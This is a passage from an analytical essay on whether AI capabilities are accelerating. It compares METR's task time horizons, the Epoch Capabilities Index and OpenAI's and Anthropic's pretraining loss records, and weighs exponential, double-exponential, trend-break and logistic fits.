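METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the new suite. It didn't re-test the models from before 2023, so its new doubling time for the whole period combines old estimates for those models with new estimates for the rest. The table shows doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR gives them.

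| Models included | Old suite (170 tasks) | New suite (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 195.8 (162–223) | 196.5 |
| 2023 to 2025 | 165.3 (129–211) | 130.8 (107–161) |
| 2024 to 2025 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

On both task suites, fits that start later give shorter doubling times, which is good evidence of a speed-up. The estimate also depends noticeably on the choice of tasks. For models from 2023 onward, the new suite gives a doubling time a fifth shorter than the old one, although the two fits cover largely the same models.

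The new tasks made the trend line steeper by lowering estimates near its start and raising them near its end. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different things. It prefers the new suite but has no fixed rule for which tasks belong in it.

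By spring 2026 the new suite was also becoming too easy for the best models, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). Using these tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates a doubling time of about 3.6 months (110 days). Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on the new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

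### How far to trust the trend

The data are weakest at the top of the scale, where the newest models are. METR had human timings for only 5 of the 31 long tasks in its January suite and estimated the rest. The suite also had too few tasks that the best models couldn't do. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, writes that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at least sometimes solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans more than three and a half doublings, or over a year of progress at the current pace.

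So few tasks separate the best models that small statistical choices can noticeably change their estimated horizons. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a curve-fitting mistake had cut its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, and those of earlier models by less. The correction makes the trend slightly less steep.

The doubling time is nonetheless much more certain than any single horizon. If every task took people twice as long as METR estimates, every model's horizon would double. The line on the log plot would move up, but its slope, and therefore the doubling time, would stay the same. Similarly, a batch of tasks that were unusually easy for AI would raise all the models' horizons together, which is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope of their trend more than any one model's horizon.

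METR treats each task's human time as exact, even when it comes from a couple of attempts or from an estimate. A reanalysis from the end of November 2026, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were far less stable. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 27-hour horizon into one of 12 or 62 hours. METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, and accounting for them raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

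Errors that differ between short and long tasks are more serious, because they change the slope of the trend. Kwa and colleagues found an example when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems with annotators' estimates of how long each would take. Models from 2024 had a doubling time of around 70 days on those problems, compared with 104 days on METR's own tasks. The annotators had underestimated the time needed most for the easiest problems, which made the weaker, older models look worse than they were and the trend look steeper.

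METR's own data could contain a bias of this sort. If the most skilled people took on the hardest tasks, METR's times for those tasks are too short for a typical expert. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR, but we can estimate how much it might matter. The time horizon rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, or about 6.5 doublings. If the long tasks take a typical expert twice as long as METR assumes, the horizon doubled one more time in that period, and the doubling time was about 13% shorter. This bias would mean that progress was faster than METR reports, but it would have to be very large to change the overall trend.

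Doublings of the time horizon may also not all represent the same amount of progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

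Leading models passed through that flat region between GPT-4 in 2023 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, just when the doubling time fell, so the speed-up may have come from the tasks rather than the models. But Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on a scale that doesn't require converting difficulty into minutes. When they rescaled these estimates to fit METR's chart, the points were almost the same as METR's. Any bend in METR's trend is therefore also in the ability estimates.

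Nguyen and Fithian's result is more worrying for the longest tasks. They studied tasks that take up to about 30 hours, and they see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that. It could level off again or rise steeply, and METR's usual straight-line method wouldn't detect the change. A doubling time measured on very long tasks may therefore not be comparable with one from 2024.

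### Has the doubling time kept shrinking?

The January figures of 196, 131 and 89 days could reflect a single speed-up rather than a doubling time that shrinks year after year, because the three periods overlap and all end in late 2025. Suppose the doubling time was seven months until the start of 2024 and three months after that. A fit from 2019 would combine five slow years with two fast ones, a fit from 2023 would include one slow year, and a fit from 2024 would include none, so each fit would give a shorter doubling time than the one before. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, might have caused such a speed-up.

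Data from 2026 can help to tell these possibilities apart. Starting the fit in 2024 instead of 2023 shortened the doubling time by 32%. That change moved the middle of the fitted period by only about six months, so the implied pace of shrinkage is about twice as fast as 32% a year. Even on the cautious assumption of 32% a year, the 89-day doubling time, which describes a period centred on early 2025, would have fallen to about 43 days by November 2026.

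Time horizons would have been very long by then. The table projects a year of growth from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 5.3 hours in November 2025.

| Assumption | Doubling time in November 2026 | Longest horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady at the 2023–2025 rate | 131 days | 36 hours |
| Steady at the 2024–2025 rate | 89 days | 89 hours |
| Shrinking by 32% a year | 43 days | Over 600 hours |
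| METR's measurements | About 110 days | Up to 27 hours |

Over 600 hours is nearly four months of full-time work. The measured horizon is less than a twentieth of that, and a factor of 2.3 in the human timings is too small to explain the gap. The new suite might still be missing some growth at the very top, but it would have to be missing more than four doublings to explain the gap.

The measured 27 hours is also below both steady projections. This isn't good evidence of a slowdown, because the tasks have changed and the starting point is uncertain. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 2.8 to 12 hours, and doubling every 110 days from the low end gives 28 hours.

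The doubling times alone are weaker evidence than the horizons. Each published doubling time is an average over some period, while 43 days would be the doubling time at the end. If the doubling time had been shrinking by 32% a year, a fit to all the models since 2024 would now give around 75 days, and a fit to all the models since 2023 around 89. METR's 110 days is longer than either, but a new set of tasks in January changed the estimated doubling time by about as much as the difference between 89 and 110 days.

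The doubling time could still be shrinking more gradually. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimated that the doubling time in METR's trend was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Another 27% drop, like the one from 2024 to 2025, would give 99 days for 2026, not far from METR's 110. By these estimates, the doubling time has shrunk two years in a row, much as a double exponential requires.

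But Greenblatt's 135-day doubling time for 2025 comes from the old suite. The January suite shortened the doubling time for models since 2023 by about 21%, and the same adjustment would reduce his figure to 107 days. In that case, the doubling time hasn't shrunk since 2025. So METR's data fit both a single speed-up followed by a steady pace and a doubling time that shrinks by perhaps a fifth or a quarter a year. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* similarly finds that four different curves fit the January data equally well.

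A fixed set of tasks would make the next comparison much more informative. In November 2027, METR should measure a doubling time of about 80 days if it is shrinking by a quarter a year, or still about 110 days if the pace has been steady since 2024.

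## Do other measures of AI capability show the same acceleration?

Most other measures of AI capability have also accelerated, though each has sped up once rather than repeatedly. Epoch AI examined four measures in April 2026 and found that three had accelerated, including METR's time horizon, while the fourth had improved at a steady pace. In November, OpenAI published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. The loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. But it had barely changed in the three years before that, which means much of the recent fall may be catching up.

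### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Because AI models soon outgrow any single test, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests, or benchmarks, into one score per model. It draws on 37 of them, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

Epoch AI assumes that each model has an ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a steepness, a. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then

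score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits C, D and a to all the known results at once. Some models have been tested on both an old benchmark and a newer, harder one, and their results link the two. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 can therefore be compared on one scale even if they have few tests in common.

The formula depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty, so Epoch AI has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. It does this by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) a score of 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) a score of 150. Each extra point multiplies a model's odds on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, as with Elo ratings, so linear growth in ECI means exponential growth in the odds.

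In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. The best model that month, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 127.3, and by November 2025 Gemini 3 Pro reached 154.0. That is a gain of 16.6 points a year, which implies a pace of roughly 9 points a year before April 2024. The earlier pace is much less certain because older models' scores have wide margins of error. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4, for example, runs from 115 to 133.

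The date is slightly odd, because OpenAI released its first reasoning models five months later, in September 2024. One likely reason is that those models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, and two connected straight lines can represent a jump only if the steeper line starts early.

ECI doesn't appear to have kept accelerating through 2025. The best score was 136.4 on September 12, 2024, when the first reasoning models came out. It rose by 10.3 points over the next 216 days and by 7.2 points over the 216 days after that. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, so this is poor evidence of a slowdown, but a steadily rising growth rate should have produced a larger gain in the second period.

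### How Epoch AI tested for acceleration

In its April study, Epoch AI judged eight candidate curves by how well they predicted results that had not been used to fit them. For ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released up to June 2024 and used it to predict later scores, then added one more model and repeated the process. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months.

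Epoch AI tested the top-ranked curve by removing one model at a time and ranking the curves again. Any curve that ranked above it in at least 5% of these trials counted as a near-tie. Epoch AI calls this "an approximate technique rather than a formal statistical test", so the study has no p-value for the acceleration.

For ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematical ability, two straight lines fit the data best overall, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models starts higher and is two to three times as steep. The result held when Epoch AI prepared the data in other ways, including one that prevents a rush of new releases from looking like faster progress.

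This is strong evidence that progress sped up, but weaker evidence about the shape of the speed-up. On each measure, several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well, and Epoch AI concludes that it can't determine a precise growth rate. The best-performing description, which gives reasoning models their own line, also benefits from hindsight, because the researchers already knew those models had succeeded when they chose to separate them.

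The three measures are not independent of each other either. Epoch AI built the mathematics index from sets of competition and research-level problems, some of which also count towards ECI, and METR's tasks mostly involve software. A quirk of mathematics and programming tests could therefore change the shape of all three curves.

### The measure that didn't speed up

WeirdML V2 tests how well models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch AI turned its results into an index using much the same method as it used for ECI, and a single straight line fitted that index best.

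Epoch AI's explanation is based on reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good results. It works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and AI companies have concentrated on those areas. WeirdML V2 also involves programming, but a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, conditions that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on.

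If that is right, the acceleration partly reflects what companies chose to train for, and abilities that are harder to check may not have sped up as much. But WeirdML V2 has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a real change of pace could have gone unnoticed.

Reinforcement learning was one of several changes in 2024. Over the same few months, companies also began to spend more computing power on each answer and to train models to write out their reasoning. The data can't show how much each change contributed.

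### One speed-up per company

The ECI trend for the whole industry follows whichever company is ahead. A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* looks at each company's best scores separately. OpenAI's growth rate roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's did not change that year but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company's growth rate was fairly steady before and after the change.

Some people attribute the break in Anthropic's trend to AI coding agents that help with research. nostalgebraist suggests it may instead come from large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic benefited from later than OpenAI did. Either way, the industry did not speed up twice. The best scores are not rising four times as fast as they did before 2024, as they would be after two speedups.

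### What pretraining loss measures

During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, or piece of text, in a vast collection of documents. To measure its loss, researchers give it text it hasn't seen and record the probability it assigns to each token that actually comes next. The loss is the average negative logarithm of those probabilities, so it is lower when the model assigns higher probabilities to the correct tokens.

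Log-perplexity is another name for the same number, and perplexity is e raised to that number. According to the AI company ZeroEntropy, a perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a guess among ten equally likely options.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) argues that loss is key to understanding AI progress. He sees most other techniques as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Loss also has a practical advantage over benchmarks, because a model can't reach a perfect score, after which a test can no longer measure improvement.

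But it has a floor, which is the amount of real unpredictability in the text and differs from one collection of text to another. For example, even an ideal predictor couldn't know which of several sensible names a programmer will give a variable.

Researchers often describe the relation between loss, L, and effective compute, C, with the formula

L = E + k / C^α

where E is the floor and k and α are constants. Each tenfold increase in effective compute removes the same fraction of the gap between the loss and the floor. Suppose the floor is 0.5 and each tenfold increase removes a tenth of the gap. A loss of 0.91 would fall to 0.87, then 0.83, then 0.80, in ever smaller steps.

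Exponential growth in effective compute should make loss fall more and more slowly. If loss instead falls at a constant rate, effective compute is growing faster than exponentially.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic published

OpenAI's record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of the company's own code. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists several of the values. The last column treats them as natural logarithms.

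| Model or stage | Log-perplexity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Model that began producing major mathematical results | About 0.76 | 2.1 |
| Range in which OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 |

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which presents METR's analysis, fits two straight lines to the log-perplexity record, leaving out OpenAI's unreleased internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year before then and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give ratios from four to ten, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish AI news site Techkoll.

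The slow line averages a quick fall in loss with a long stall. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Nearly all the decline before 2026 therefore came in a single step of 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which took a year at most. The sevenfold ratio compares the latest period, when loss fell quickly again, with an average that consists mostly of the stall.

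*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which Anthropic published on December 4, shows that the loss of Anthropic's models also fell over time. According to Techkoll, METR's researchers think this loss also fell faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss had kept declining before 2026. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their values aren't directly comparable.

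The measurements have weaknesses. OpenAI concedes that its sample of unseen text is small. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The newer method produces longer tokens, which are harder to predict, so an equally good model would have a higher loss. If the figures weren't corrected for this, they could hide some progress in 2024 and make the later break look sharper.

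The philosopher Toby Ord also objects that OpenAI tested its models on code, which recent models train on more heavily. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov measured the loss of 19 models on web pages, code and miscellaneous text. The three sets of results agreed closely, which suggests that testing on code rather than other text makes little difference, at least for those models.

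### Why did OpenAI's loss fall so fast?

The most ordinary explanation is that OpenAI fixed its pretraining and released a backlog of improvements together. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) calls this "the null hypothesis to beat" and criticises METR for leaving it out. gw says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The model's date is very close to that of METR's break.

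OpenAI would also have had spare computing power once pretraining worked again. gw estimates that five or six months separate Spud from the base model of GPT-6.2. The largest training runs take three to four months by outside estimates, so OpenAI had time to scale up at least once more.

More compute and better algorithms have both lowered loss in the same way, so loss alone can't show how much each contributed.

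AI assistance is harder to assess as an explanation. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key*, reports METR's estimate that research at Anthropic was moving twice as fast by October 2026, mainly because of AI. If AI assistance were the main cause of OpenAI's break, we would expect a similarly sharp break at Anthropic, but Anthropic's is less clear. The timing also fits poorly, because the research behind a model released in February 2026 took place in 2025 or earlier, when AI tools were weaker. Pachocki suggests that an avalanche of pretraining advances might come in 2027.

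The size of the change also supports the explanation that OpenAI was catching up. Under the formula above, a sevenfold steeper fall means that the growth rate of effective compute rose more than sevenfold. If the effective compute behind OpenAI's base models had been doubling every year, it would now be growing at least 128-fold a year. A company recovering from a stall could manage that for a short time, but it is hard to imagine such growth lasting.

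At 0.156 a year, OpenAI's figure would fall from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 in about five or six months. The next year should help show what is causing the fall. The pace should slow as the backlog runs out if the fall came mostly from a backlog, but hold or increase if AI-assisted research is driving it.

### Why the capability indexes didn't bend

METR's researchers find no break in early 2026 in either ECI or the METR Capability Index (MCI), which Kinniment and colleagues describe in their November update. A sharp break in loss should appear in these indexes too, because lower loss generally goes with better benchmark results.

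Pretraining loss doesn't measure what models gain from later training. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with roughly the same pretraining loss but ECI scores of 127 and 149. That 22-point gap is about 16 months of progress at ECI's recent pace, and much of it came from reinforcement learning. Kaplan says that large-scale reinforcement learning also greatly increased the capabilities of Anthropic's models but hardly changed their loss.

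In a note of December 5, three METR researchers proposed that models differ in two ways: how well they predict text, and how effectively they use additional tokens when they answer. A model that uses a long chain of reasoning well can do much better on benchmarks without improving its loss. ECI and MCI measure this skill because they let models write at length. Loss doesn't, because the model has to predict each token of an existing text. Techkoll reports that the researchers think OpenAI's models have relied on the two abilities in different proportions over time.

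This would explain why ECI rose quickly in 2024 and 2025 while OpenAI's loss stayed flat. It explains 2026 less well, because the gains from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning would have had to slow at about the same time as loss began to fall for the indexes to stay on a straight line. The researchers present their idea as a hypothesis, in a format that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

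Two simpler explanations are also possible. Anthropic had caught up with OpenAI by then, so a break in OpenAI's loss may not have changed the industry's best scores. The indexes may also be too noisy to show a change within nine months.

Ivanov roughly estimated how much of the improvement in capability is not explained by lower loss. He predicted the ECI scores of the 19 models, whose weights are all public, from their loss and release date. Among models with equal loss, scores were 6.9 points higher for each year later the model was released (95% confidence interval: 4.8 to 9.0). The best public-weight models' scores rose 13.3 points a year, so about half of their progress came from something other than lower loss. The proportion may differ for the leading companies' private models.

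None of these measures has clearly sped up twice, let alone kept speeding up as a double exponential would.

| Measure | What the data show | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | 90% faster growth from 2024, with no further break in early 2026 | One break |
| Time horizon, in Epoch AI's study | Faster growth with reasoning models | One break |
| Mathematics index | Faster growth with reasoning models | One break |
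| WeirdML V2 | A single straight line, from limited data | No change |
| OpenAI's pretraining loss | A long stall, then a rapid fall from February 2026 | One break, probably in part a recovery |
| Anthropic's pretraining loss | A continuing decline, perhaps faster in 2026 | Possibly one break |

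## Can the data tell a double exponential from other curves?

The data can't yet tell a double exponential from other curves. Even if METR's time horizons grow double exponentially from here, its chart probably won't show it clearly before 2029. The data have been more useful as evidence against a slowdown. In February 2026 three researchers argued that time horizons might already be levelling off, but new models soon went far past the ceiling implied by the researchers' curve.

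### Why a close fit proves little

Many curves fit the data on AI capability closely, because the points are few and noisy. The trend is fitted to models that set a record when they came out, and METR used 11 of these for its new task suite in January 2026. Each model's time horizon is also uncertain, often by a factor of two in both directions. METR thinks this is mainly because a different set of tasks would have given a different result.

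Curves with more adjustable numbers also have an unfair advantage in fitting data. An exponential has two, its starting level and its growth rate. A double exponential has a third, which sets how quickly the growth rate climbs. When that number is close to zero, the curve is almost an ordinary exponential, so the best-fitting double exponential never fits worse than the best-fitting exponential, even if growth is perfectly steady. A curve with 11 adjustable numbers could pass exactly through 11 points and still predict the twelfth badly.

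Statisticians often correct for this by charging a curve for its complexity. A common way to do so is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = n·ln(S/n) + k·ln(n)

Here n is the number of data points, k is the number of adjustable numbers and S is the sum of the squared errors. A lower BIC is better. With 11 models (n = 11), an extra adjustable number lowers the BIC only if it cuts S by more than about 20%.

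Testing a curve is usually more convincing on data that played no part in fitting it. METR's own method shows why. METR normally estimates a separate β, the steepness of the success curve, for each AI model. In March, it tried giving all the models the same β. This simpler version can't fit the known results as closely, but it better predicted results on groups of tasks that METR had held back. Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 12 measures of predictive accuracy, and the simpler version did better on 11 of them.

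Neither remedy deals with the choice of start date. On a log plot, METR's data since 2019 bend upward, while the data since 2024 look fairly straight. An analyst can therefore get either acceleration or a steady exponential by choosing when to start.

*(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* compared four curves that predicted held-back results almost equally well but gave very different forecasts. AI models would reach tasks that take a person 125 years in July 2032 if growth is exponential, or in December 2029 if the growth rate rises by equal steps. If growth follows an S-shaped curve, they would almost certainly never reach them. The analysis also tested a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the estimated date hardly moved from the one assumed at the start, so the data contained almost no information about it.

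### A plateau that didn't arrive

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* that METR's data support a plateau about as well as they support exponential growth. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) lists the paper as *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*.

Ge and colleagues fitted a logistic curve to the time horizons of the 15 record-setting models in METR's data, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. A logistic curve grows fastest at its inflection point, where it is halfway to its ceiling. Ge and colleagues found that this point had already passed, on June 6, 2025, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found that it would be far in the future.

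Ge and colleagues' curve fits the data much better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But they measured errors in minutes, which gives the longest horizons nearly all the influence. An error of 20% on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes counts more than 100 times as much as an error of 50% on GPT-4's five minutes. METR fitted its exponential to the logarithms of the horizons, where equal percentage errors count equally, so it was bound to do badly when errors were measured in minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. A similar mismatch had earlier made a hyperbolic curve look better than an exponential on METR's data, but the exponential did better once both curves were fitted in the same way.

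The difference between the two errors is also small compared with the uncertainty in the measurements. A mean squared error of 27 corresponds to a typical error of about 5 minutes, and one of 340 to about 18 minutes. METR's interval for GPT-5 ran from 68 to 281 minutes.

METR rejects logistic fits for two reasons. It has seen no sign that growth in time horizons is slowing, and the early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", or ceilings. A logistic curve at a tenth of its ceiling still grows at 90% of its original percentage rate, and a slowdown that small wouldn't show up in METR's data. METR is right that fitting a logistic curve can't locate a distant ceiling, but for the same reason its data can't rule one out.

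A ceiling close to current levels is much easier to test. Ge and colleagues' inflection point falls between the releases of o3 (a horizon of 94 minutes) and Grok 4 (109 minutes). The ceiling should be twice the horizon at that point, or a little over three hours.

METR had published a higher figure before the paper came out. In December 2025 it estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes, though the interval included values below the ceiling. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, was about 12 hours. Without publicly available tasks it falls to 7 hours 11 minutes, still more than twice the ceiling. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had reported horizons of up to 27 hours, about eight times the ceiling.

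METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, but this can't explain the gap. The January suite raised any model's horizon by at most 55%, which would raise the ceiling to only about five hours.

METR's long-run exponential was also too low. If the time horizon had doubled every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's, it would have reached between nine and ten hours by November 2026, about a third of the measured value. Although the logistic curve had the smaller error on the old data, it had the larger error on the new data.

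Ge and colleagues were wrong about where the curve was heading, but this failure partly supports their broader argument that a good fit to 15 models is weak evidence about the next model. They said they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, rather than to make a rigorous one, and that continued exponential growth was plausible.

### One line or two?

The same evidence can support a trend break or a double exponential, because both bend a log plot upward. A trend break is fitted as two straight lines that meet, which takes four adjustable numbers: a starting level, two slopes and the date of the break. To get a better BIC than a single line, this fit has to cut the squared errors by roughly a third.

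On METR's record-setting models since 2019, they do. The advantage also holds in thousands of repeat fits, each of which leaves out a random fifth of the models. The date of the break is less certain. In half of the repeats it falls between late February and early May 2024, but in one in twenty it falls at the start of 2023 or earlier. It is hardly ever later than mid-May 2024, four months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model. As with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a sudden jump in ability could have made the estimated date too early.

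If a model fits better than a single straight line, that shows only that the log plot bends. To tell whether the bend is a double exponential, we need to compare a smooth curve with two straight lines that meet at a corner. On METR's data up to GPT-5, a double exponential looks almost the same as a plain exponential and has a very similar error, so its third parameter improves the fit little.

Epoch AI's April study compared the two shapes more directly by including a double exponential among its candidate curves for time horizons. The best-performing description used separate lines for reasoning models and other models, but its lead over the smoothly accelerating curves was small. It has one more adjustable number than a double exponential, but that does not automatically make it better at predicting unseen data.

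The older models offer some further evidence for a trend break. When *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* added them to its analysis, a kink appeared that a single smooth curve fit poorly. A trend break therefore describes the past slightly better than a smooth curve does. The pace may still not stay constant from here, since another break could come at any time.

### Adding up S-curves

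Exponential growth can continue even if every individual technology levels off, as long as new ones keep arriving. Kurzweil explained the long rise of computing power this way, and Ge and colleagues apply the same idea to AI in their second model:

h = γ₁ · b · (1 + γ₂ · r)

Here h is the time horizon, b is the quality of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning. Both b and r follow logistic curves over time, and r counts only for models trained to reason. The constants γ₁ and γ₂ set how much each contributes. The formula multiplies the two because reasoning needs a good base model and makes that model much more useful.

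In this formula's fit to METR's data, base models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning was projected to pass its own in June 2026. On this view, reasoning kept growth going after base models had begun to level off.

This model did better than the single logistic curve, but its forecast was still too low. The forecast stays close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026, when doubling every seven months from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a horizon of about six hours. Reasoning would then be about halfway through its rise, so the ceiling should be around 12 hours. METR measured 27 hours in November, more than twice that. This counts against the forecast but isn't decisive, because individual horizons are uncertain.

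Ge and colleagues also prove that the product of any number of logistic curves with evenly spaced inflection points grows exponentially until the first inflection point. Its growth rate then declines in roughly equal steps, reaching zero after the last inflection point.

But the percentage growth rate of such a product can never rise. When quantities multiply, their percentage growth rates add, and a logistic curve's growth rate only falls. The theorem therefore can't account for the faster growth since 2024. The formula with b and r can, because of the 1 in the brackets. Before reasoning exists, the bracket equals 1 and has no effect. Afterward, the bracket's growth rate adds to that of the base model.

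The overall curve then depends on how often new technologies arrive and how much each one adds. Suppose each eventually multiplies the time horizon by ten. If one arrives every two years, the horizon grows exponentially on average. If they stop arriving, it levels off. The growth is double exponential only if the number of arrivals per year grows exponentially or each new technology brings many more doublings than the last. S-curves are therefore compatible with every forecast under discussion. Ge and colleagues conclude that we can't determine from the data whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is coming, and they leave that question to people who know the technology.

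*METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the January update, predicts more specifically that growth in time horizons will slow, probably in 2026 or 2027. It attributes the rise from about threefold growth a year before 2024 to tenfold a year afterwards to reinforcement learning. Companies could increase their spending on this training very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but not once it takes up a sizable share. METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months still amounts to tenfold growth a year. However, it is an average over many models, so it could hide a recent slowdown, and the predicted period has another year left.

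### How long until the curves separate?

Suppose the longest time horizon was 27 hours in November 2026 and was doubling every 3.6 months. If growth is exponential, this pace continues. If it is double exponential and the growth rate doubles every two years, the number of doublings after t years is about 9.62 · (2^(t/2) − 1). The table shows the time horizon in hours for both curves and for an exponential with a slightly shorter doubling time.

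| Date | Exponential, doubling every 3.6 months | Exponential, doubling every 3 months | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2026 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| May 2027 | 86 | 108 | 95 |
| November 2027 | 272 | 432 | 427 |
| May 2028 | 864 | 1,730 | 2,540 |
| November 2028 | 2,740 | 6,910 | 21,200 |

After one year, the double exponential is ahead of the first exponential by a factor of 1.6, which is less than the uncertainty in a single model's horizon. The gap reaches a factor of two after about 15 months and a factor of four after about 20.

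Those figures assume that we know today's pace exactly. The interval around METR's January estimate of the doubling time since 2023 extended to 18% below the central value, and a similar error would turn 3.6 months into three. An exponential with a three-month doubling time reaches 432 hours after one year, almost the same as the double exponential. A measurement of about 430 hours in November 2027 would therefore fit either curve, and we could not tell them apart until the following year.

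We can also run the formulas backwards to March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4. The exponential with a 3.6-month doubling time gives GPT-4 a horizon of 20 seconds, and the double exponential gives it 13 minutes. METR's estimate is 3.5 minutes, with an interval of 1.6 to 6.9 minutes, so neither formula fits GPT-4. A double exponential that matches both GPT-4 and the current pace needs a growth rate that doubles only about every 3.7 years. It would reach about 340 hours in November 2027 and 7,300 hours a year later, which is still close to the three-month exponential.

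The number of new models needed to detect a double exponential depends on how quickly the growth rate is rising. Suppose METR measures a record-setting model every three months, about the rate at which they appeared between 2023 and 2025, and each horizon has an independent error of up to a factor of two. If the growth rate doubles every two years, the upward bend in the log plot would become statistically significant after a little over two years, or nine or ten models. If it doubles every 3.7 years, this would take about three years and 13 models. Results for older models on the same tasks would shorten the wait by helping to establish the earlier part of the curve.

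In practice it could take longer, because the curves separate at task lengths that are very hard to measure. A task of 2,740 hours is more than a year of full-time work, and one of 21,200 hours is more than ten years. METR's January suite had no task longer than 30 hours. METR can't wait ten years for someone to finish a task, so it would have to estimate how long the work takes. When it checked its estimates for much shorter tasks against people's actual times, about one in five was wrong by more than a factor of four.

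## How well do the curves describe ability in real work?

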